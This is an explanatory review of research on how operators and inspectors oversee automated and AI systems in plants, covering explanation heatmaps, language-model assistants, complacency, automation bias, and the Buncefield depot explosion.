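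According to Pharmer and colleagues, a meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) found that transparency improved accuracy, speed and situation awareness, and made people depend on automation more. Pharmer and colleagues describe the gain in accuracy as large in one place and as small to medium in another, so it is clearer that accuracy improved than by how much. Greater dependence is a benefit only when the automation outperforms the person, as it did in many of these experiments.

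In a review for Australia's defence science agency, Bhaskara notes that the highest level of transparency did not always produce the best outcome. This is consistent with the third nuclear experiment and the doubts about the SAT model.

### Newer experiments and professional operators

*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people should choose how much information they see, since too much may distract some and too little may leave others guessing. Greater transparency again made people more accurate, but those who could choose their level were no more accurate than those with a fixed setting. This may be because operators don't know which information would have revealed an error until after they miss it.

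*Calibrating reliance on automated advice* describes an experiment, again on vehicle missions, that tested warning people when their trust was inappropriate. Some participants received a warning message with advice to take their time and check the display carefully. The message did not improve their accuracy or add to the benefit of transparency. General advice to be careful may not help someone who doesn't know what an error would look like.

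Fewer studies involve professionals. A doctoral thesis on ships that steer themselves, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, includes an experiment with 34 navigators. Showing them the system's reasoning affected their situation awareness and task performance but not their workload, and the thesis concludes in favor of transparency. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft cite the navigation research as a reason for caution about transparency when decisions are urgent, since a navigator who is reading about a maneuver has less time to stop it.

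Like control room operators, the navigators supervise a system that mostly runs itself. But a navigator can look out of the window at the other vessel, while a control room operator may depend on the same sensors as the controller. If a dirty scanner wrongly shows that the paper is too wet, a transparent display will show a clear and sensible reason for adding steam. To detect the error, the operator also needs a second source, such as a hand-held moisture meter or a sample from the reel.

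## Do explanations help workers catch an AI system's mistakes?

An inspector can check an AI system more directly than a control room operator can check a controller, because the inspector can look at the product. An explanation can speed this up by showing where to look. In experiments, this has worked well when the explanation marked the right place and the fault was easy to recognize. Marks in the wrong place have made people miss faults they would otherwise have found.

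### How a heatmap marks an image

Some inspection software learns only from pictures of good products. This suits factories, which have plenty of good products and can't photograph every possible defect in advance. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, tested software of this kind on circuit boards at a Siemens factory in Switzerland. It works like this:

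1. Engineers give the software 50 pictures of faultless boards for each of four types of board.
2. The software compares each new picture with the faultless ones and measures how similar their structure is.
3. It converts the similarity into a quality score from 0 to 100. A score below 90 means that the board is probably defective.

The heatmap comes from a similar comparison, but it keeps a separate result for each part of the picture. The software overlays yellow, orange or red on areas that differ from a good board and blue on areas that match, so a component mounted the wrong way round shows up under a bright patch.

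From a score of 84, a worker learns only that something may be wrong somewhere on the board. The bright patch on the map shows the worker where to check. The worker rejects the board if the component there is wrong and approves it if the patch is only dust. The map may also help when the score is too high. The score summarizes the whole image, so a small defect might barely lower it but still show up as a bright spot.

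Other inspection systems use a neural network trained on labeled examples, which needs a different kind of map. A common method, Grad-CAM, works back from the network's output to find the areas of the image that influenced it most, but those areas may not contain the defect. Different methods can also draw different maps for the same prediction. On chest X-rays, Senoner and colleagues found that Grad-CAM's maps had an average correlation of 0.92 with those from one other method and 0.63 with those from another.

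A map can therefore mislead by highlighting a harmless area even when the prediction is right, making a wrong prediction look convincing, or failing to highlight a real defect.

### The Siemens experiment

In 2021, 56 employees on one shift took part, including some quality engineers and team leaders. Senoner and colleagues analyzed the results of 48 of them, who had an average of 13.8 years' experience. Each had up to 35 minutes to approve or reject 200 pictures of boards, 28 of them defective, with a picture of a faultless board for comparison. All saw the same quality scores, and 26 also saw heatmaps. They knew the AI could make mistakes but not how often.

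The main measure was balanced accuracy, which gives good and defective products equal weight:

balanced accuracy = ½ (share of good products approved + share of defective products rejected)

A worker who approved every board would be right 86% of the time but have a balanced accuracy of 50%. The AI alone approved 169 of the 172 good boards and rejected 26 of the 28 defective ones, for a balanced accuracy of 95.6%.

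| | Workers with scores only | Workers with scores and heatmaps | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defective boards rejected | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Right predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | |
| Typical time per board | 5.0 seconds | 4.9 seconds | |

Workers without heatmaps did worse than the AI on average, so a factory that added such workers to check the AI would have made its inspection less accurate. Of the 26 workers with heatmaps, 19 did better than the AI. The average gain from heatmaps was 7.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0).

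The evidence that heatmaps helped workers catch the AI's mistakes is limited, because the AI was wrong about only five boards. It flagged three good ones and missed two defective ones. Workers without heatmaps followed 15 of the 110 wrong predictions they saw, and workers with heatmaps followed 4 of 130. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.007), but five other boards might have given a different result.

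The heatmaps did more to help workers accept good advice than to help them catch bad advice. Over 200 boards, a worker without heatmaps wrongly overruled the AI about 13 times and wrongly followed it less than once. With heatmaps, the worker wrongly overruled it only about 3 times, and this drop in under-reliance made up about 95% of the errors prevented. The vehicle experiments showed the same pattern, although here the explanation also helped people catch bad advice.

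Workers with heatmaps also approved defective boards that the AI had correctly flagged. They missed about 2 of the 28 defective boards each, the same number as the AI, but they caught nearly all of the defects that the AI had missed. The AI had therefore flagged at least 47 of the roughly 51 defects that this group missed in total. A second look whenever a worker approves a flagged board might catch many of these.

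Senoner and colleagues repeated the experiment online with people who had no special experience with circuit boards. Heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, nearly as much as they had raised the factory workers'. People therefore didn't need years of experience to benefit from the maps, perhaps because anyone can compare a marked component with the same component on a good board.

### Radiologists and a harder judgment

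In another experiment in the same paper, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. All of them saw an AI score, and 52 also saw Grad-CAM heatmaps. This AI was weaker, with a balanced accuracy of 82.2%, and it too was wrong about five images.

Heatmaps raised the radiologists' balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%. But radiologists with heatmaps overruled only 50.8% of the wrong predictions (132 of 260), compared with 57.7% (176 of 305) for those without. The paper gives no statistical test of this difference. A rough test that treats every judgment as independent gives p ≈ 0.10, so the heatmaps may not have done any harm. By the same calculation, their true effect on the share of wrong predictions overruled could plausibly lie anywhere from a 15-point drop to a 1-point rise. They are therefore unlikely to have helped radiologists catch these mistakes as much as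 they seem to have helped the Siemens workers.

The contrast is clearer in the signal detection measures, which are based on each group's average rates. Accepting here means following the AI's prediction.

| | Sensitivity (d′) | Bias (c) |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens workers, scores only | 2.6 | −0.21 |
| Siemens workers, with heatmaps | 4.1 | −0.17 |
| Radiologists, scores only | 0.8 | −0.20 |
| Radiologists, with heatmaps | 0.9 | −0.45 |

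The Siemens workers became much better at telling right predictions from wrong ones, while the radiologists mostly became more willing to agree with the AI. This still made the radiologists more accurate, because the AI was right about 45 of the 50 images and radiologists without heatmaps rejected more than a quarter of its right predictions. The two groups of radiologists found the same share of the lesions (90.4%), but those with heatmaps wrongly reported lesions in about 23% of the healthy X-rays, compared with 32% for those without.

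The two experiments probably had different results largely because the marked area was easier to check in one than in the other. A worker can see that a component is missing, but a radiologist still has to decide whether a marked shadow is a lesion, and the color may make it look more suspicious without adding any evidence. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of research on clinicians working with AI, also found that explanations and displays of uncertainty had both positive and negative effects.

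### When the highlight is in the wrong place

Senoner and colleagues did not vary whether the heatmap marked the right place. Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023) did, in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, by simulating an AI system and placing its highlights by hand.

Two experiments each tested 30 people from a German university's pool of volunteers. Participants had five seconds to look for one small fault in a picture of a mold holding 81 chocolate bars. Before each picture, they learned whether the AI had judged the chocolate faulty. In one half of each experiment, a red box also marked the supposed fault. The first experiment used six kinds of fault, ranging from easily seen air bubbles to hard-to-see fractures. The second used only fractures.

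The table gives the share of wrong decisions:

| What the AI did | Experiment 1, no boxes | Experiment 1, boxes | Experiment 2, no boxes | Experiment 2, boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detected the fault and marked it | 19.3% | 5.0% | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| Detected the fault but marked another bar | 17.2% | 27.4% | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| Missed the fault, so no box appeared | 23.3% | 25.9% | 43.1% | 50.9% |
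| Flagged good chocolate | 7.9% | 8.1% | 9.5% | 6.7% |
| Passed good chocolate, so no box appeared | 1.9% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 2.2% |

Only the changes in the first two rows were large enough to confirm. Correct boxes almost eliminated errors on the hard faults, while misplaced boxes nearly doubled them.

Eye tracking shows that the misplaced boxes did this by shortening participants' search of the rest of the mold. In the second experiment, participants spent 1.6 seconds searching the rest of the mold when a box marked the wrong bar, compared with 2.6 seconds when there was no box. They looked at the real fault in 54% of trials with a misplaced box and 75% of trials with no box. The first experiment showed the same pattern, with smaller differences. Most participants searched less, but few skipped the search completely.

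These participants would have done better to trust the AI blindly, because it had correctly judged the chocolate faulty. When they saw a perfect bar in the box, they often concluded that the whole mold was fine, so a bad explanation led them to under-rely on a correct prediction. Checking the marked bar was sensible, but finding no fault there showed only that the box was in the wrong place. If a colleague reported a failing roll and pointed to the wrong bearing, a good mechanic would check the other bearing too.

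When the AI flagged good chocolate, checking the box helped participants decide faster. In the second experiment, participants with boxes decided in 3.1 seconds instead of 4.1, without making more errors.

On balance, the boxes helped people in the second experiment, cutting errors across all trials from 24.3% to 12.5% and average decision time from 3.4 seconds to 2.2. If people continued to react to right and wrong boxes as they did there, boxes would reduce missed faults as long as more than about 45% of the boxes on faulty molds were in the right place, compared with 82% in the experiment.

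An average like this can hide a serious problem with one kind of fault. Suppose an inspection camera on a paper machine marks holes correctly but usually marks a reflection instead of a faint crease. Its heatmaps could be right 80% of the time overall and still lead inspectors to miss most of the creases. The 45% rule therefore matters for each kind of fault separately.

### Why the two factory results can both be right

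At Siemens, Senoner and colleagues counted how often workers overruled wrong predictions, so their result is about explanations that help workers notice errors. The chocolate experiments showed a different effect, in which bad explanations made people doubt correct predictions, because the harmful boxes came with predictions that were right. Some of the Siemens heatmaps may also have marked the wrong place, but the experiment did not measure the resulting harm separately.

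When an explanation marked a spot with nothing wrong, workers at Siemens seem to have dismissed it easily, and so did the participants in the chocolate experiment. Müller and colleagues point out that their pictures contained no harmless marks that someone could mistake for a fault. Earlier studies found that false highlights did more harm in radiology and baggage screening, where harmless things often look suspicious.

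Missed faults are harder to compare because the simulated AI never drew a box when it missed one, so participants got no help finding those faults. The Siemens workers saw a heatmap for every board, including boards the AI had passed, so a missed defect could still have shown up as a bright spot. That may be why heatmaps helped them catch defects the AI missed.

The effect of a box also depends on how hard the fault is to see. Without boxes, participants missed a third of the fractures even after learning that the AI had found a fault. With fractures alone instead of mixed faults, the benefit of a correct box rose from 14 points to 31, but the harm from a misplaced box also rose, from 10 points to 25. People rely on a highlight more when they can't easily find the fault themselves, so heatmaps are likely to be most useful on the products where a misplaced one does the most harm.

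The participants in the chocolate task also had less reason to trust the system, which was completely right in only 70% of trials, while the Siemens AI was right on 97.5% of the boards. Inspectors who have used a good heatmap for months might search the rest of a product even less than the students did.

Real products can also have several faults. Müller and colleagues mention another of their studies, in which a small group of participants stopped looking for more faults after the AI had highlighted one. This matters if the factory repairs the marked fault and ships the product, but does no harm if any fault sends the product to scrap.

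### Explaining a fault prediction

A heatmap suits a picture, but most fault predictions come from columns of sensor readings and maintenance records. A common explanation for these is a list of how much each input raised or lowered the prediction. One widely used method, SHAP, divides the difference between this prediction and the average one among the inputs. For a roll on the paper machine, the list might look like this:

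| | Chance of failure within two weeks |
|---|---|
| Average for all rolls | 3% |
| High vibration at the drive-side bearing | +24 points |
| Age of the bearing | +10 points |
| Bearing temperature | +3 points |
| Prediction for this roll | 40% |

If a mechanic has just replaced a bearing but the software's records still list the old one, a worker can spot the error from the bearing's age in the list, but not from "40%" alone.

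A faulty sensor can still mislead the crew, as the dirty moisture scanner could. If the vibration sensor has come loose, the list will show high vibration as the main reason, as it would for a failing bearing. An inspector can check a heatmap by looking at the marked component for a second or two, but the crew can't see inside the bearing. The crew can see from the list which sensor to test, but the list may also make the prediction look so convincing that nobody tests it.

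This kind of explanation could also help when a plant moves software between machines. The *2026 Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Smart Manufacturing* notes that models trained on one machine or factory often perform poorly on another. If the list shows that a prediction depends mainly on speed, and the crew knows that their machine always runs faster than the one the software was trained on, they have a specific reason to doubt the prediction.

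Experiments outside factories give little reason to assume that explanations help workers catch an AI system's mistakes, though such a benefit is plausible. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared AI advice given without explanations to advice explained with important features, similar examples or both. It found no evidence that any of these explanations improved people's reliance on the advice. Experienced maintenance technicians might do better, but a plant would have to test that using its own system's predictions.

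### Assistants that answer in words

Plants are also trying out assistants built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. If an operator asks why the drive-side bearing is running hot, the assistant searches manuals, maintenance logs and sensor data, and the language model uses the results to write an answer. According to *Retrieval-based and Fine-tuned LLM Approaches for Industrial Asset Health Monitoring* (2026), such an assistant can link an abnormal reading to possible failures, the equipment involved and suitable maintenance. The paper also warns that a wrong answer may mislead the people who act on it.

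A citation can work like a heatmap because it shows the operator where to check, and it can fail in the same ways. The assistant might give the right advice but cite a page that doesn't support it, and an operator who opens that page may reject the advice. Or it might cite a real page about a different model of pump, which makes wrong advice look well founded.

Some evaluations of these assistants only measure what people think of the answers. *Intelligent Manufacturing Support* (2025) describes an assistant that answers questions from equipment manuals at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. Three people with experience of manufacturing equipment rated its answers to six prompts about machine use, troubleshooting and safety. Ratings like these can reveal unclear or unhelpful answers, but they can't show whether an operator would notice a wrong one, because nobody had to make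 a decision that could turn out right or wrong.

A larger experiment measured decisions and opinions separately. Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, gave 134 managers from industrial companies three tasks using simulated machine data. Some could question an assistant that had access to machine signals, alarms and maintenance records. The others used a dashboard with the same data. The average scores for accuracy were:

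| Task | Assistant | Dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 93% | 86% |
| Middle | 87% | 83% |
| Hardest | 47% | 50% |

The assistant's advantage was clear only on the easiest task, and the overall difference was too small to confirm. Managers who used the assistant reported less mental effort on all three tasks, including the hardest, where they were no more accurate. A survey of effort alone would have overstated the assistant's benefit. After each task, the managers rated how likely they would be to act on the information without any other source, and the two groups' ratings did not measurably differ.

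The experiment is limited evidence about operators. Managers may know less about the machines than the people who run them. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, so tiredness could explain part of the drop in accuracy. The assistant used GPT-4o, a model well behind current ones, so a newer assistant might do much better on the hardest task, but its remaining mistakes would not necessarily be easier to spot.

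Written explanations may make an AI system's mistakes harder to spot. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier research in which people believed plausible written explanations without examining them closely. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), people judged the quality of tutors' responses with help from an AI system. Seeing the system's written reasoning made them more likely to accept its correct suggestions but less likely to reject its wrong ones.

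*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found a similar tendency in an experiment with reasoning puzzles. People who read a language model's explanations recovered from 16.2% of the AI's wrong answers, while people who saw its estimated probability of being right recovered from 37.5%. The differences among the forms of support fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). Participants rated the explanations and the probabilities almost equally for understanding (4.10 and 4.21), so an explanation can evidently feel clear without helping people see that the answer is wrong.

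One promising alternative is to show people the evidence without the AI's conclusion. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several forms of AI help with fact-checking, on claims where the AI's confidence was fairly low. When the AI's judgment was correct, people who saw search results and the evidence the AI had gathered, but not its judgment, were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 61.5% for people without this help. This was the only form of help in the study that improved accuracy when the AI was right without reducing it when the AI was wrong.

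In a mill, an assistant could show the operator the relevant paragraph of the manual and the last day's temperature readings before giving a diagnosis, or instead of one. This takes longer to read, so it suits a bearing that has been warming up for hours better than a sudden upset. The operator also needs to see which machine the manual covers and which edition it is, because even an accurate quotation is bad evidence if it comes from the wrong manual.

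## Why do operators over-rely on systems that usually work, and what reduces it?

Operators can over-rely on a system by failing to watch it, which researchers call complacency, or by following its advice when it is wrong, which they call automation bias. They are most tempted to do both when the system usually works, because skipping a check then rarely has consequences.

### Failing to look and accepting wrong advice

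Complacency means failing to check an automated system when one should. For example, a paper machine crew that should have been checking the moisture scanner may learn that its reading has frozen at 6% only when the sheet comes off wet. Automation bias includes two kinds of error. In a commission error, people follow wrong advice, as when fault-prediction software wrongly flags a bearing and the crew replaces it, although the readings on the same screen point to the oil pump. In an omission error, people miss a problem because the system did not flag it. An omission error can look just like complacency, so the two ideas overlap.

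Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), reviewed the research on both and concluded that attention plays the central part in each. Complacency occurred when people had several tasks at once and the manual ones competed with the automated one. In their account, it builds up roughly like this:

1. Other work needs the operator's attention, and the automated task seems to need little.
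2. The operator looks at the underlying readings less often.
3. The system keeps working, so looking less has no bad consequences, and the operator looks less still.
4. When the system fails, the operator has not seen the readings that would reveal it.

A failure that the operator notices pushes attention back toward the system, at least for a while.

The account also covers people who look at the right reading but don't notice that it contradicts the advice. Making operators open a screen therefore doesn't guarantee that they check anything. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, noted the same problem with the older practice of having operators keep a written log to hold their attention, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

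Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners. Experts may know better where to look, but they can't monitor everything. A typical nuclear control room may have more than 8,000 displays and controls, according to *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, a report by Watkins, Grasso and colleagues for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

People can miss more automation failures when the automation's reliability is constant than when it varies. In a 1993 laboratory experiment reported in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people do two manual flight tasks while automation monitored the engines. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some people and alternated between high and low for others. Those with constant reliability detected about 33% of the automation's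 failures, compared with 82% for those with changing reliability. People monitored the engines well when that was their only task.

That experiment counted the failures people detected, not how often they checked. Manzey and colleagues did count checks in their simulated chemical plant, and found that people likewise left green lights unchecked when the lights were almost always right.

### When a missed failure is not complacency

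An operator can check a system as often as is worthwhile and still miss a failure. Suppose the moisture scanner starts to drift about once in 500 hours, and each hour of unnoticed drift wastes the equivalent of 30 minutes' production. The crew can test the scanner against a paper sample, which costs the equivalent of three minutes. If the crew tests it every T hours, a drift lasts T/2 hours on average before somebody finds it. The average cost per hour is then

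c/T + λLT/2

where c is the cost of a check, λ is the number of failures per hour, and L is the loss for each hour that a failure goes unnoticed. The cost is lowest when T = √(2c/λL), which here is ten hours.

| Time between checks | Cost of checking, per hour | Cost of drift, per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3.00 minutes | 0.03 minutes | 3.03 minutes |
| 10 hours | 0.30 minutes | 0.30 minutes | 0.60 minutes |
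| 40 hours | 0.08 minutes | 1.20 minutes | 1.28 minutes |

A crew that checks hourly loses five times as much as one that checks every ten hours. But if an unusual drift breaks the sheet after two hours, a crew on the best schedule, every ten hours, has a four-in-five chance of missing it. A manager looking back at the break may well call that crew complacent.

To show that an operator was complacent, an investigator needs to know how often the operator checked the system and how often checking would have been worthwhile. How often checking is worthwhile depends heavily on the stakes. If unnoticed drift did a hundred times as much damage, the crew should check every hour. It also depends on how often the system fails, and operators can only guess at that if nobody keeps a record of failures.

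### Losing the skill to take over

After noticing a failure, operators have to run the process themselves, and Bainbridge argued that automation takes away the practice this requires. Designers automate what they can and leave operators with the rest, which usually includes monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails.

She described how manual skill fades. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. A veteran who has only watched the process for years may control it like an inexperienced operator. When the process swings, such an operator can't easily tell whether the plant still has a fault or the last adjustment was too large. Operators usually have to take over when the process is already behaving strangely, which requires more skill than normal running.

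Operators' knowledge of the process fades too. People more easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge worried that early automated plants were relying on former manual operators, whose skills the next generation would not have. Zuboff saw something similar in the pulp mills, though she was more concerned with making sense of data than with losing practice.

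Operators who take over from automation also lack a current picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has to respond to a failed controller within a minute does not have time to do this.

A good controller can make this worse by hiding the first signs of trouble. Suppose a steam valve on the paper machine slowly clogs. The controller opens it further to compensate, so moisture stays at 6% until the valve is fully open. Moisture then climbs, and the crew takes over a machine that the controller can no longer correct. Bainbridge recommended that automation monitor for unusual adjustments like this and fail obviously.

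In her paper, she argues from earlier studies rather than an experiment, and she doesn't estimate how quickly operators lose skill. She mentions one automated plant where operators switched the process to manual at night unless managers were present, which she takes as a sign of how much skill matters to people. Running the process manually may also have kept the operators in practice.

### Does more automation make failures harder to handle?

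If automation takes away operators' practice and attention, more automation should make failures harder for them to handle. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. Automation can increase by taking over later stages of a job or by doing more within a stage. On the paper machine, the stages might be collecting vibration readings, diagnosing a worn bearing, choosing a repair or a lower speed, and slowing the machine.

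Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues tested the idea in 2014 by combining 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues recount in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that more automation went with better routine performance and lower workload, but also worse performance after failures and poorer situation awareness. The average rank correlation with the degree of automation was 0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for performance when people had to take over. These correlations measure how consistently the results rose or fell, not by how much. Harm seemed most likely when automation went beyond analyzing information to choosing actions.

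In an earlier experiment, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* found the danger one stage later, when automation carries out actions. People benefited most from this kind of automation, but only under normal conditions. When the automation failed, people recovered less well if it had been carrying out the task for them.

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubt that any of this applies to real plants. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments used people other than students. Three of those four measured situation awareness and found no measurable loss of it with more automation. The fourth, with airline pilots, found better routine performance but worse performance when the automation failed.

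Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that anyone can rank real plants by degree of automation. A plant combines many controllers, interlocks and automatic sequences, and crews use them in different combinations. The researchers tried to classify six realistic scenarios from a 1998 nuclear simulator study by counting what the automation did and for how long. According to their slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, they could justify almost any ranking, depending on the formula. Some airlines had similar trouble and dropped their rigid definitions of automation levels after using them in training and operations.

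Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, had licensed nuclear crews carry out procedures in a full-scope simulator for their main test. A computerized system did varying amounts of the work. They report that situation awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. They found no effect on workload or on how well crews handled failures.

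Wickens and colleagues made five objections:

- The procedure system itself never failed. The "failures" were faults in the plant, such as a valve that would not close, and a working support system might well help with those.
- The measure of situation awareness asked which readings were important, not what they were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.
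- The operators' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them further out of the loop.
- Eight crews may have been too few to reveal a difference.
- The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine work and failures.

The first and most serious objection is that a crew might handle a stuck valve better with an automated procedure and still do worse when the procedure skips a step. Jamieson and Skraaning's experiment is good evidence that more automation does not always dull a crew, but it provides little evidence about what happens when the automation itself is wrong. In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), they answered each objection and kept their skeptical conclusion.

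The student experiments have the opposite weakness. Researchers made the automation fail, but the participants had learned the task within hours and had few skills to lose. It is therefore still unclear whether more automation leaves licensed crews less able to cope when it fails.

In the commission's simulator report on automation, workload and trust, Watkins and colleagues compared two arrangements in simulated emergencies at a nuclear plant. In management by consent, the automation waits for the operator's approval before acting, while in management by exception, it acts unless the operator objects. Management by exception sped up some responses, but it did not consistently lower workload and sometimes raised it, especially on simpler tasks. Operators may feel more hurried when they have to object in time than when they have to approve.

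Trust did not differ measurably between the two arrangements, although they require very different things of the operator. People who expected automation to be perfect had higher workload and more variable performance. A plant could ask operators about this expectation before training, though the report doesn't establish that changing it would help.

### The stuck gauge at Buncefield

Early on December 11, 2005, gasoline overflowed from a storage tank at the Buncefield oil depot, north of London, and exploded. The blast and fire injured more than 40 people but killed nobody. Five companies later paid almost £10 million in fines and costs, according to HSE's *Buncefield response*. The *Buncefield* report by the Competent Authority, Britain's safety and environmental regulators, explains how staff came to rely on a false reading.

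The tank began filling at 6:50 on Saturday evening, and a gauge displayed its level in the control room. At 3:05 a.m. the gauge stuck, so the displayed level stopped rising while the tank kept filling. The control room had about two and a half hours to notice before the tank overflowed at 5:37. The vapor exploded just after 6:00.

Several other sources could have revealed the problem:

| Source | What it could have shown | Why it did not help |
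|---|---|---|
| Three high-level alarms | The tank was nearly full | They used the same stuck gauge |
| A separate high-level switch | The tank was too full, at which point it should also have stopped the flow | It lacked a padlock that held its test lever in the working position |
| The pipeline's flow rate | Fuel was still arriving | The supervisors could not see this data |
| The displayed level itself | The level had stopped rising during a delivery | Its window was at or near the back of a stack on the only screen |
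| The gauge's history | It had stuck 14 times since the end of August | Staff did not record every case, and the operations manager did not know how often it happened |

The flow rate would have been especially useful. Shortly before the explosion, it rose from 550 to 900 cubic meters an hour without the supervisors' knowledge. Even at the lower rate, ten minutes' flow would have filled about 1.5% of the 6,000-cubic-meter tank. A supervisor who saw that much fuel arriving while the level reading stayed flat would have had good reason to suspect the gauge, unless trucks were drawing fuel from the tank just as fast. Without the flow data, supervisors could estimate the flow only from the rise in level, which the same gauge measured.

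Later versions of the gauging system could make this comparison automatically and raise an alarm when a reading unexpectedly stopped changing, but the depot had not upgraded. The screen also showed an emergency stop button, but nobody had ever connected it, and some supervisors didn't know that.

The supervisors relied on the alarms to tell them when to act because the control room gave them little else to use. This can look like complacency, but they did not trust the equipment very much. They had put a small alarm clock in the control room, partly to remind them when tanks were nearly full, and one had asked for a backup high-level switch because the gauges were becoming unreliable.

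Their workload also fits Parasuraman and Manzey's account of attention. Supervisors worked 12-hour shifts, sometimes 84 hours a week, and had other duties besides watching the tanks. On the night of the accident, they seem to have been confused about which pipeline was filling which tank. The handover form covered only one of the three pipelines, and two large deliveries of gasoline were arriving at once.

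The gauge had stuck about once a week on average, and each time somebody freed it by raising it and letting it settle, or called in the contractor. Because none of these failures ended in an overflow, busy shifts may have wrongly concluded that a sticking gauge was more of a nuisance than a danger. Managers would have seen from a complete log that the depot's main level reading was failing every week, and from an inspection of the switch that it had no working backup.

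The Competent Authority put most of the blame on management. The judge who sentenced the companies spoke of complacency in their approach to safety, not in a supervisor's attention to a screen.

### Practicing with a system that fails

Remedies that target attention have to give operators a reason to check a system that is nearly always right. One is to let operators see the system fail during training. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008). Their 24 participants ran a simulated process with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. Some had seen the aid make rare wrong diagnoses during training. Verifying a diagnosis required looking up certain information, and the researchers recorded how much of it participants looked up.

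Participants who had seen the aid fail checked more, but still less than a full check required. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, the people who followed it tended to be those who had checked least. This evidence is useful because it measures checking directly against what was required, but it comes from only 24 people over a short time. The extra checking may fade within months of training.

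The main drawback of checking a system's advice is the time spent on advice that was right. Suppose a mill's software gives 100 diagnoses a year, 95 of them right, and a full check takes 20 minutes. Checking everything takes about 33 hours and catches at most five errors, so each error takes nearly seven hours to find. That is worthwhile if a wrong diagnosis leads to a day's lost production, but not if it leads to an unnecessary half-hour inspection.

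Plants should stage these failures in a simulator, not on the running machine. Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting the real system if it were made to fail more often to keep them alert. Telling people to be careful is easier than either approach, but the warning messages in *Calibrating reliance on automated advice* did not make people more accurate.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

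An inspector who judges a product before seeing the AI system's answer will notice if the two disagree. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this order of work with 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with an AI system's help. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong, and found it less useful. Deciding first therefore reduced their reliance on the AI without making them better at telling good advice from bad.

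Rejecting an AI's advice can lead to many more errors when the AI is more accurate than the person. In the 2026 study by Berger and colleagues, people who had already decided on their own answer accepted 34% of the AI's right answers and rejected 80% of its wrong ones when they disagreed with it. At those rates, if a person and an AI disagreed 100 times, with the AI right in 70 cases and the person right in the other 30, the person would end up right in about 48. Someone who always followed the AI would be right in 70. The study doesn't show that deciding first caused people's reluctance to accept the advice.

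Deciding first also takes as long as doing the job without help. It suits rare, slow decisions that are expensive to get wrong, such as whether to stop a paper machine for a suspect roll, but not an inspector with five seconds for each board or a crew in an emergency.

A milder version is to show the evidence before the AI's conclusion, or to leave the conclusion out. In the fact-checking experiment in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), evidence alone worked better than the other forms of help. People still had to read the evidence, but they had something to start from.

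### Running the process by hand

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. If that was not possible, she thought the plant had to provide a simulator. Manual practice could help with both parts of the problem because it maintains operators' skill and makes them look at the readings.

The evidence that returning control to people from time to time helps is stronger for attention than for skill. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* treats the benefit as an established finding and reproduces it in a computer model of how people monitor automation. That research concerns whether people notice failures, and doesn't show that a few minutes of manual running in steady conditions prepares a crew to run the plant manually in difficult ones.

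On the paper machine, 20 minutes of manual steam control in each eight-hour shift would take about 4% of running time. If hand control spoiled an extra 5% of the paper made in those minutes, the mill would lose about 0.2% of its output, or one minute of production per shift. That is a small loss for the practice operators would get, but on a reactor where a mistake could cause a release, the same 20 minutes might be far too dangerous.

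Simulators avoid that risk. Bainbridge thought a very simple one could teach the basic behavior of a process, but that fast and accurate reactions required a realistic one. Neither kind can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies as well as set responses. She also saw that the plants that least need manual control may need to spend the most on training, which is hard to justify to a manager whose automation hasn't failed in years.

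### Adding an independent reading

The supervisors at Buncefield needed a second reading that was independent of the gauge, and training would have done little for them. *Buncefield report targets level gauging systems* (Process Engineering, 2007) reported that the official board investigating the accident highlighted the potential safety benefits of newer level sensors and noted that mechanical gauges of the kind used there could fail in several ways.

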